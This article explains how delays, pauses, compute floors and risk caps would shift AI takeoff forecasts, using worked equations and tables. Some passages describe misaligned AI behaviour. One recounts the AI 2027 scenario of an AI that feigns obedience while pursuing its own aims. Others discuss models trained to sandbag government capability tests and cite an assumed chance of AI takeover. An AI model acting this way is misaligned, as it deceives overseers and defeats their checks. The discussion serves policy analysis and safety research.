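# Could Oversight and Deployment Delays Slow AI Timelines? How Delay Enters Takeoff Forecasts

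## Kinds of delay and what a takeoff forecast predicts

An AI timeline is a forecast of the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a stated milestone. The milestone can be narrow, such as AI that fully automates a company's coding work (which the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder), or broad, such as AI that performs every cognitive task in the economy. Forecasters estimate the date by measuring or guessing how fast algorithms improve, how much money companies spend, and how much compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI) that money buys. Safety reviews, testing requirements, staged releases and pauses in training also take time, and a forecaster has to decide how much of that time delays the milestone.

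In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it bought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The delay he announced at the end of November was much shorter. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Adding up such announcements will not show whether they amount to a year, because some delays overlap with work that would have gone on anyway and add almost no time, while others recur with every new model. A rival may also reach the milestone on the old date whatever one company does.

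Even the length of a single delay can be hard to establish. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The post still accepts that something moved, because Anthropic's share prospectus of October 26 had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there carries legal risk. Estimating the delay's effect on a timeline also requires knowing when the milestone would have arrived without it, and no document records that date.

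### From a plan to a released model

To build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, a company first chooses a design and size and sets aside chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, describes the stages that follow. Developers collect, clean and filter the training data. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they alternate between further training and tests until the results meet their specification. They then combine the model with an interface, filters and tools, deploy it, and continue to update it.

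These stages often overlap. A company can test a model before post-training ends and prepare the next pre-training run while testers are still working on the previous model.

After training a model, a company has it to itself for a period before public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally from February 24, 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. The known figure for GPT-5 is three weeks, and Delaney and colleagues conclude from it that the internal period has shortened. But that figure covers only the access OpenAI gave to outside testers, and the company may have had the model for longer.

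How a company uses an unreleased model matters a good deal for timelines. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, singles out the use of such models to design, train or improve later models as potentially concerning. Amodei cited the growing use of AI to build its successors as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down.

Three kinds of delay follow from this sequence, according to the stage they hold up:

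- A **release delay** adds time before customers may use a finished model. The company can go on using it.
- An **internal-use delay** adds time before the company may use its own new model, above all for AI research.
- A **training delay** adds time before or during the training of a new model.

One announcement can include all of these delays. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that, besides delaying the start of training, Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while testing continued.

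ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes release delays from restrictions on companies' inputs or methods, such as their compute or their use of AI to automate research. It counts only the restrictions as pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, because a company that holds back a finished model can keep building the next one. This is roughly right, but release delays can slow capabilities indirectly, since revenue from released models helps pay for later training runs.

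### What a takeoff forecast predicts

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research work to far exceeding human experts. Forecasters define its start and end differently. The classic definition, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, runs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, to superintelligence. Because both terms are vague, the newsletter prefers to measure takeoff by its effects in the world, for example by how many years of ordinary progress in batteries, materials or robotics happen in one calendar year.

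Most such forecasts rest on a feedback loop. Once AI does part of the work of AI research, which consists of writing code, designing experiments and studying the results, the same staff get more done and the next model arrives sooner. That model can do a larger share of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Scott Alexander's explanation on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, starts with a coding assistant that does one per cent of the work of creating a new AI and ends with an AGI that does all of it.

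The loop can also stall. A training run takes months no matter how many AI researchers are available, and building a chip factory takes longer. If those steps limit progress, most of the extra AI workers will sit idle until the run finishes or the chips arrive.

The best-known attempt to put numbers on the loop is by Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. The capability of a model depends on its effective compute, which combines the amount of calculation in training with the quality of the algorithms:

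effective compute = software quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Takeoff time is then a distance divided by a speed. Davidson's best guess for the distance is a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, or four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. With human effort alone, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff would take eight years. Modeling human investment more fully, with more bottlenecks, raises the estimate to about twelve.

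AI's own contribution then shortens the best-guess takeoff from twelve years to five. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles. It can rise further because AI does its own half in much greater quantity, up to a limit set by the tasks that still need people. In general, automating a share *x* of the tasks raises output by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*) and, with Davidson's best guess for how strongly the remaining tasks limit output, at most 1/(1 − *x*)³. That is between 1.25 and about 2 for a fifth of the tasks, and between 4 and 64 for three quarters. Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he considered plausible. The median takeoff was about three years, with one run in ten below 0.8 years and one in ten above 12.5.

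The size of a delay means little unless you know how long the takeoff lasts. Three months is about 3% of an eight-year takeoff, 8% of a three-year one, and nearly a third of one that lasts 0.8 years.

The calendar dates in the 2023 report are out of date. Its model assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten already found far too late. The model's structure has held up better, and the AI Futures Model, a more recent takeoff forecast, contains the same kind of loop.

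Davidson's simulation assumes no lag between developing an AI and deploying it. He corrects for this by hand, making takeoff roughly 30% longer in general to allow for deployment lags and other frictions, while putting more weight on a sudden jump in capabilities. The correction covers "standard processes of testing and iterative deployment" but not an unusually large effort to slow down, such as a delay of more than six months out of caution about catastrophic risk. His estimate that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year also assumes no such effort. Both are therefore no-slowdown forecasts, which assume no deliberate pause or binding regulation. Anyone who adds oversight to Davidson's own estimates should add only the time beyond ordinary testing, to avoid double-counting.

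### Pass-through, with a worked example

Pass-through is the number of months a milestone moves for each month of delay imposed. If pass-through is one, each month of review makes the milestone a month later, and if it is zero, the review has no effect on the date.

Suppose a company needs six months to train each generation of its models, trains them one after another, and reaches the milestone when it releases the fourth. A regulator now requires a three-month review of every model before release. The company may train the next model during the review, or it may have to wait until the review ends. The table gives the month of release in each case.

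| Model | No review | Review overlaps with next training run | Next training run waits for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | 21 | 27 |
| 4 | 24 | 27 | 36 |

If the next run can start during a review, every model comes out three months late. Four reviews take twelve months in total but delay the milestone by only three, a pass-through of 0.25. Over ten generations, the pass-through would be 0.1. If the next run has to wait for the review to finish, the delays accumulate, so the fourth model is twelve months late and the pass-through is one.

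Most real cases will fall in between, because a company can do some preparation during a review but not all of it. If each review lasts *r* months and holds up the next run for *w* months, model number *N* comes out *r* + (*N* − 1) × *w* months late. For example, if a three-month review holds up the next run for one month, the fourth model comes out six months late.

The choice of milestone also changes the answer. If the example had dated the milestone to the end of training, when the company first has the fourth model, overlapping reviews would not have delayed it, and reviews that hold up training would have delayed it by nine months. Davidson similarly distinguishes the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of impact, meaning what AI actually does in the economy. He expects deployment delays to slow impact, while competition may limit them in strategically important fields. A stop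 to training would have the opposite effect, holding back capabilities while impact could keep growing. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow, businesses would still find new uses for the existing ones.

The example is a poor guide to internal-use delays because it has constant steps and no feedback loop. A company that is not yet allowed to use its new model for research can still train the next one with help from an older, weaker model. It loses the extra help the new model would have given, and this loss grows as AI does more of the research. The feedback loop would also shorten each successive generation, so a fixed waiting period would take up a growing share of each cycle.

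### Three questions for every case

*Did the delay hold up a step that the milestone depended on?* According to Rodriguez, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests. That pause would delay the milestone by its full length only if the milestone depended on that run and no useful work could continue without it. Anthropic continued smaller research projects during its own delay, which suggests a pass-through below one. But it also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, which slows capability research in a way that changes in dates don't capture.

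*Did others carry on?* If the milestone is the first arrival of some capability anywhere, a company that stops alone can postpone it by no more than its lead over its closest rival. Amodei says that the leading American companies are often a few months apart, and that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Because a company's lead limits what it can delay alone, Lifland (2026) argues in the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the many years of slowdown he considers necessary would probably require an international agreement. But ChinaTalk puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American work, so holding back American models would slow their followers too.

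*Was the lost time recovered afterwards?* A pause in training does not stop chip factories, and researchers may go on improving algorithms, so two of the factors in Davidson's formula can keep growing. The next run may then be larger and better designed than the one it replaced. Computing power that builds up this way is called a compute overhang. But Rodriguez notes that each week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and the best researchers. If the company then has less money for its next training run, a six-week wait could set it back by more than six weeks.

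## Compute limits in the AI Futures Model

Davidson's formula ties capability to effective compute, so a rule that reduces the compute available for AI development should delay the milestones. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that defined the Automated Coder, has built a more detailed model of the same loop. In August 2026 the group used it to project the effect of a US government limit on the share of compute that companies may use to improve their models.

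### From compute to milestones

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the stage ends with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. One milestone in this stage, before superintelligence, is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

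The same equations run through all three stages:

1. Effective compute, here training compute times software efficiency, determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.
2. AI and human coders together supply coding labour. Twice as many coders produce less than twice the output, and tasks that still need people hold back the rest.
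3. Coding labour (*L*) and the compute available for experiments (*K*) determine how many experiments the company gets through (*X*), with *L* and *K* both adjusted for diminishing returns:

   X = (α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

4. Multiplying *X* by research taste gives research effort (*R*), which improves software efficiency (*S*):

   dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × R

Better software raises effective compute, and the loop starts again. In the third step, α is the weight on compute and ρ describes how easily labour and compute replace each other. The forecasters' median for ρ is about −0.15. A negative ρ means that neither can fully replace the other, so a company with unlimited coders and a fixed stock of chips eventually reaches a ceiling. In the fourth step, β describes how much harder each further improvement becomes.

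Whether takeoff is fast depends mostly on research taste. If taste improves fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips. This happened in 38% of simulations using the December 2025 estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders.

The model also requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The AI Futures Project first made this estimate by extrapolating the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete. In August 2026 it added two other methods, which extrapolate the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

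The simplest uplift calculation uses three estimates from Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group: AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. The date would be spring 2029 if the present speed-up were only 1.2-fold, the top of the range METR found in a study that METR thinks understated the effect.

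### Latest medians, and what they assume

In April 2026, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and reported that Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again, with the team's medians for the Automated Coder ranging from 2027 to 2030. A reader commenting on a crosspost of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI less than two and a half years away, so no later than early 2029.

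The forecasters adjust the model's output using their own judgment. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He also forecast a faster takeoff than the model does, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In August Brendan Halstead, another member of the team, lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. He also gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would stretch any takeoff to at least six months.

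None of these adjustments allows for a deliberate slowdown. The group's supplementary materials had implied otherwise, but its August update acknowledges that the forecasters "hadn't thought much about this" and that some had explicitly assumed no slowdown. They now forecast what will happen if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow it. Davidson's forecasts also assume no slowdown.

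Here too, a forecaster should add only the delay beyond ordinary testing. METR mostly measures models that companies have already tested and released, so the time-horizon trend probably includes the usual release delay.

The August update also requires a company to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms. In earlier versions, the company benefited as soon as it discovered them. The change makes very fast takeoffs less likely and adds a step that a training delay can hold up. It also lets the group test policies that reduce the compute available for development.

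### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

The group wrote about slowing down in a story before it could test policies in a model. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The company's AI, Agent-4, pretends to obey while pursuing its own aims. When evidence of this emerges in October 2027, the story splits into two endings.

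In one ending, OpenBrain and the government keep racing against China. In the other, the committee overseeing OpenBrain votes to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, returns to older systems whose reasoning its staff can follow, and builds safer successors from there. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence, to transfer most of the trailing American companies' compute to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

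The slowdown ending gives the leading company more compute, which lets it pause and still stay ahead. Superintelligence arrives in spring 2028, a few months later than in the race ending. The AI Futures Project chose that interval for the story, so it is weak evidence of how long a real slowdown would last. The scenario's dates already look early, since the group estimated in August 2026 that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

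### The open letter and the proposals

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,000 people had signed when the AI Futures Project responded, and the total later passed 1,300.

The letter asks for the ability to slow down and does not specify a speed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls the term "pacing" vague and notes that a paced form of automated research could still improve AI much faster than today. According to Zvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the letter, also has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate above the present one. Such signers therefore want a delay relative to a forecast in which research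 speeds up sharply. If research never speeds up, their version of pacing may cause no delay.

About a week after the letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options: a full pause, minimum shares of compute for other uses, a ban on doing AI research with models less than about nine months old, and a cap on risk.

In a full pause, the government would require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. In the model, training and experiment compute then fall to zero. Since ρ is negative, no amount of coding labour can make up for the missing experiment compute, so *X* is zero and software stops improving. In reality a little progress would continue, because staff could still make existing models cheaper to run and companies might generate training data for use after the pause. Pass-through would be close to one while the pause lasted,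 unless the company made up time afterwards. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until rules that allow training to resume are ready.

**The compute floors.** Under the second option, companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves 5% for improving capabilities. The group assumes the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so it models a total of 10%. In the equations, the floors reduce the compute for training, for experiments and for running AI coders.

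If a company had been spending half its compute on capabilities, the floors would cut that compute to a fifth of its previous level. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a stripped-down version of the AI Futures Model, allows a rough estimate of the resulting delay. Under its assumptions, training compute was growing 2.6-fold a year at the start of 2026 and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that rate, a fivefold cut in training compute would set effective compute back by between seven and eight months.

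Research would also slow down. METR raises compute to a power between about 0.5 and 0.9 to calculate research output. With the same number of researchers, a fifth of the compute would give between a quarter and just over two-fifths of the previous output, with a midpoint of about a third. A month under the floors would then produce about ten days of ordinary software progress, a loss of about 20 days, or a pass-through of roughly two-thirds.

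The AI Futures Project ran its model with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median inputs and presented the results as curves, without stating the delay in months in the text. Its floors begin when companies reach the Automated Coder, so they delay only top-expert-dominating AI and superintelligence, not the Automated Coder itself. The group says the United States could generally gain "at most a year or so" by acting alone, but it derives this limit from the time China would need to catch up.

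Under the fourth option, a risk cap, independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the danger of its operations, and the government would set a maximum. The group's example assumes a 1.5-year takeoff, measured from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, and a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed. The cap would reduce that chance to about 40%. The group calculates that with three frontier companies, each could incur an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

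A 1% monthly cap on each company's risk fits a takeoff of 18 months, over which three companies running at the cap would together reach about 42%. If the cap stretched takeoff to 30 months, the total would be about 60%, and holding it to 40% would need a monthly cap of about 0.6%. The monthly cap therefore has to fall as takeoff gets longer, unless the extra time makes each month safer than the cap requires.

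The AI Futures Model has no variable for risk, so the cap affects its forecasts only through what companies do to comply. The group suggests that companies might agree on safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. That loss would equal about 17 months of software progress at METR's fivefold yearly rate. Later in takeoff, when software improves faster, the same loss would cause a much shorter delay. The percentage alone is therefore not enough to calculate the delay.

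### Why fixed floors buy time early

The AI Futures Project found that fixed floors add time mostly at relatively low capability levels. The group considers this a weakness because it wants the extra time late in takeoff, when the risks are greater and AI is good enough to help with safety research.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose takeoff lasts 18 months and consists of four equal steps in capability, each quicker than the last because AI does more of the research. Suppose also that the floors cut progress to a third of its normal speed throughout.

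| Step | Months at full speed | Months under the floors | Months added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 27 | 18 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The floors slow every step by the same proportion, but the early steps are longest, so half the added time comes in the first step. The last step, with the most capable AI, takes two months longer.

The example leaves out growth in the company's total compute. Because a floor fixes a share of compute, the amount left for capabilities grows with the total. If total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the 10% left for capabilities matches the original 50% after about 20 months. Growth would therefore shorten the delays in the table, especially in the later steps. But in the model, experiments depend more on compute when coding labour becomes plentiful, so the same cut slows research more. The group's result implies that this effect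 is too weak to reverse the pattern.

Under the proposal, the government would measure each company's models, including unreleased ones, and could raise the floors as capabilities grew. Raising the floors would shift some of the added time later. A risk cap would do this more directly, because it would be most restrictive when development was most dangerous.

The starting date matters too. The group also ran the floors from several starting dates and left them in place indefinitely. Starting earlier delayed the Automated Coder more and lengthened the takeoff after it less. The equations suggest two reasons:

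- If the floors start at the Automated Coder, the sudden loss of training compute falls within takeoff, and the company has to make up the lost ground there. If they start earlier, it has already absorbed the loss.
- A later Automated Coder arrives in a world with more chips, so even a tenth of a company's compute is a large amount.

Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he suspected takeoff might be extremely fast if the Automated Coder came late, because so much compute would have accumulated by then.

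Starting compute limits today might produce a long delay before the Automated Coder but a short one between it and superintelligence, a trade-off that a single number for the delay would hide. The team agrees that aggressive limits should begin at roughly the Automated Coder, but its members disagree about beginning now. Some think it would be clearly good on balance, and others neutral or only weakly good. Another argument for starting early is that a government that plans to wait may never act, or may recognise the milestone only after AI has passed more dangerous ones.

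### Objections and replies

METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, compared with eight in its own model. It objects most to the one that determines whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. Changing that parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and METR doubts that anyone can define time horizons precisely enough to estimate it. METR's simpler model has a median of 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research. METR expects any reasonable model to forecast superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

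The August update partly answers this. The uplift and revenue methods give dates for the Automated Coder close to the one from the time-horizon method, and the group now gives uplift the most weight. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people guessed the inputs to all three methods. Lifland also saw the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing his uplift parameters.

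Agreement about the date is also weak evidence of how far a compute limit would move it. That depends mainly on how much research slows when experiment compute falls, and the group says that only some of its parameter values rest on data. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. If he is right, floors would cause less delay by slowing research than the model projects, though they would still make training runs smaller. Barnett also found that the compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubles every year, so a limit could matter more later than his historical cases suggest.

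**Enforcement.** The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could impose limits today with essentially no further preparation. A commenter on its blog disagrees. No existing law mentions compute shares or training runs, and the Defense Production Act is meant to increase factory output, so a court might reject its use to restrict data centres. A new law would need an agency, funding and a rule, which typically takes 12 to 24 months to write. The commenter estimates that this would take four to six years in total, which from August 2026 means 2030 to 2032. By most of the team's median forecasts, the Automated Coder would arrive before then, so the rule could not delay it.

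Another commenter replies that Congress passed emergency laws within days of the September 11, 2001 attacks, and that the executive branch already presses AI companies without a specific statute. Four to six years is a reasonable estimate for ordinary legislation, but a serious accident could make it much faster. A forecaster has to estimate the chance of such an accident separately from the effect of the rule.

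The group would rely on auditors with employee-level access to check how companies use their compute. Commenters object that the only example of such access, METR's at Anthropic, is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it when an audit threatened a training run. One commenter suggests giving AI auditors a legal right of entry, as bank examiners have.

Companies could game the customer floor to help their own research. For example, an outside firm might buy model time, generate training data with it and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data, and would enforce the ban with whistleblowers and auditors. Companies might also train their models to perform badly on the government's capability tests. The group thinks auditors could detect this by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks and by using AI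 to search the companies' research records for signs of such training.

The safety floor is easier to abuse, because much research improves both safety and capabilities. Zvi likes the idea of a minimum for safety but sees obvious problems in defining what counts. The group would discourage abuse by requiring companies to publish their safety research, so a company that did capabilities research under the safety heading would pay for all of the compute and share the results with its competitors. But companies that have to publish everything may keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a floor of about 5%, allow some exceptions, and raise the floor once the system worked.

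The group's 10% figure assumes that only a fifth of the safety compute effectively advances capabilities. If half of it did, capabilities would get the equivalent of 17.5% of the company's compute. In the earlier example, research in the model would then run at nearly half its original speed instead of a third.

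## A pause while computing power keeps growing

Under the AI Futures Project's compute floors, a company always keeps some compute for improving its models. A pause stops that work completely, but total compute keeps growing, so the company may restart with far more than it had when it stopped. Because of this compute overhang, a pause can delay a milestone by less than the length of the pause.

Suppose a milestone takes 12 units of research and a company completes one unit a month. It pauses for six months at the start and resumes with enough extra chips to complete one and a half units a month. The research then takes eight months, so the company finishes in month 14 instead of month 12. The six-month pause delays the milestone by two months, so pass-through is a third. In practice, pass-through depends on how fast compute grows during the pause and how much that growth speeds up research.

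### A takeoff equation with growing compute

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economics paper, models a single company between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI. The speed of progress depends on how capable the company's model already is and on how much compute goes into research:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x·K)^ε

- *F* is capability, which runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI.
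- *K* is the company's total compute, and *x* is the share it spends on capability research.
- φ(*F*) is how productive research is with a model of capability *F*. It rises with *F* because better models do better research.
- ε is how strongly research speed responds to compute.

In the main scenario, compute doubles every six months whatever the company does, and ε is one half, so four times the compute doubles the speed of research. A model at the end of takeoff makes research ten times as fast as a model at the start does. The company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months. Progress starts slowly and speeds up, so the company passes the halfway point in capability only in month 15.

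These inputs are judgments. The 18 months come from the AI Futures Project's worked example of a risk cap, and Gan describes the compute growth, the exponent and the tenfold speed-up as illustrative. The results therefore show what the scenario implies and are not estimates of a real takeoff.

Dividing both sides of the equation by φ(*F*) and integrating shows the effect of a pause. The left side becomes the total research that takeoff requires, which a pause does not change. The right side adds up the company's research capacity month by month. Capacity is proportional to e^(γt), where γ is ε times the growth rate of compute. With γ equal to ln 2/12 per month, capacity doubles every year.

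At full speed the company finishes in month *T0*, and its accumulated capacity is proportional to e^(γT0) − 1. If it pauses for *d* months beginning in month *z* and finishes in month *T*, it accumulates capacity before and after the pause:

(e^(γz) − 1) + (e^(γT) − e^(γ(z+d)))

Setting the two totals equal gives the finishing date:

e^(γT) = e^(γT0) + e^(γ(z+d)) − e^(γz)

With *T0* at 18 months and a 12-month pause at the start, the right side of the equation is 2.83 + 2 − 1 = 3.83. Takeoff ends in month 23.2, about 5.2 months late, which matches the figure in Gan's appendix. The other figures in this table are calculated from the same equation.

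| Length of pause | Delay if begun at the start | Delay if begun in month 6 | Delay if begun in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 months | 1.6 months | 2.2 months |
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 3.3 months | 4.4 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 7.0 months | 9.3 months |

An early pause delays the end of takeoff less than a later one because the company loses months when it has little compute and makes up the work when it has more. At the end of an 18-month takeoff, research capacity is 2.83 times what it was at the start, so a very short pause at the start has a pass-through of about 0.35, and one in month 12 has a pass-through of about 0.7.

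The formula no longer contains φ(*F*), so the strength of the feedback from better models to faster research affects the result only through the 18-month length of a full-speed takeoff. This helps a forecaster, since nobody has measured φ(*F*), but that length is hardly better known.

A pause delays some milestones more than others. After a 12-month pause at the start, the next improvement in capability arrives the full 12 months late, the halfway point about six months late, and the end of takeoff 5.2 months late. Gan counts the full 12 months as the lead the company gives up, because a rival could overtake it at any level of capability.

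If compute also stops growing during the pause, the company restarts exactly where it left off and finishes the full 12 months late. This could happen, for example, if a government froze data centre construction or investors stopped funding it.

A limit on research after the pause has the same effect. After a year, the company in the scenario has four times as much compute. If it spends 12.5% of that on capability research instead of 50%, it has the same research compute it would have had a year earlier, and it repeats the original path 12 months late. A regulator could therefore keep the company from catching up without limiting chip production, if it could enforce the lower share.

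### How the answer changes with the inputs

The next table shows how much a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff delays its end, with one input changed at a time. Takeoff at full speed still lasts 18 months unless the table gives another length.

| Change to the scenario | Delay |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.2 months |
| Compute grows 2.6-fold a year instead of fourfold | 6.6 months |
| ε is 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 3.1 months |
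| Full-speed takeoff lasts 9 months | 8.1 months |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 2.0 months |

The 2.6-fold growth rate and the exponent of 0.9 come from METR's simpler model. According to Gan, the median forecasts for this stretch in the AI Futures Model run from 9 to 18 months, depending on the forecaster, and the 90th-percentile forecasts run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Gan also tests the 36-month takeoff as a slow case.

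The delay a pause causes depends most on the length of takeoff. In a nine-month takeoff, the company has little time to benefit from the extra compute, so most of the delay remains. In a three-year takeoff, compute grows 64-fold regardless of the pause, and a year lost at the beginning causes little delay by the end.

The equation includes the effect of compute on research speed but does not separately count the benefit of larger training runs. In the AI Futures Model, training compute raises capability directly, so a company could jump ahead with its first big run after a pause, and the real delay would be shorter. The equation also leaves out a cause of longer delay, because Gan's company returns to full speed on the day the pause ends. A real company would need months to design and train a model suited to its new chips, and it would lack the lessons of the smaller runs it skipped.

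### A smaller research share instead of a pause

The same equation gives the effect of a lasting limit. Cutting the research share from 50% to 10%, roughly the effect of the AI Futures Project's floors, divides research capacity by the square root of five (about 2.24) and lengthens the 18-month takeoff to about 28 months. Gan's example holds the share at 7.7%, and the formula reproduces its published result, a takeoff that ends in month 30.

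If capacity were constant, dividing it by 2.24 would stretch 18 months to 40. The projected time is shorter because the company's compute keeps growing. By month 14, a tenth of its compute equals half of what it had at the start.

About nine of the ten added months come before the halfway point in capability. The second half takes 3.7 months under the limit, compared with 2.9 at full speed. This agrees with the AI Futures Project's finding that fixed floors add time mainly at low capability levels. A year-long pause at the start leaves even less time for the second half, 2.1 months.

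If research depends more on compute, with ε at 0.9, the year-long pause causes a delay of 3.1 months instead of 5.2, while the 10% share causes a delay of nearly 13 months instead of about 10. Anyone who thinks compute is the main limit on AI research should therefore expect a short delay from an early pause that leaves chip supplies alone, and a much longer one from a rule that limits how many chips go into research.

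### A risk ceiling has no fixed delay

The delay from a pause or a research share doesn't depend on how well safety research goes, because the takeoff equation has no term for safety progress. To model a cap on risk, where safety progress does matter, Gan adds a monthly probability of catastrophe that rises with capability and falls as the company accumulates safety knowledge. When the probability reaches the cap, the company slows down and moves the freed compute into safety research.

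Gan fits the productivity of safety research to the AI Futures Project's judgment of how far a risk cap could reduce the chance of catastrophe. Gan then sets the cap at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, the level that causes exactly 12 months of delay. If safety research is half as productive, the same cap causes a delay of 25 to 33 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, 52 to 76 months. The lower figure in each range assumes that the total danger of a full-speed takeoff stays the same. The higher figure assumes that the models are as dangerous as before, so weaker safety research also makes the full-speed takeoff riskier.

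Under any schedule, the company's ability to meet the ceiling depends on how productive its safety research is. Before any safety work, the final model in the scenario is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the company has to halve the danger almost six times. With all its compute on safety research and the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. With 30 months for the whole takeoff (18 at full speed plus a year of delay), the company cannot meet the ceiling if productivity is below 57% of the fitted value.

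The order of the work still matters. The best general-purpose schedule Gan examines puts all compute into safety research for a year, then repeats the full-speed path with 12.5% of compute and uses the rest for safety. This keeps the delay to 12 months as long as productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value, but customers get no compute until takeoff ends in month 30. A forecaster who expects a risk cap should therefore give its delay a wide range that reflects uncertainty about safety research more than uncertainty about takeoff.

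### When compute itself slows down

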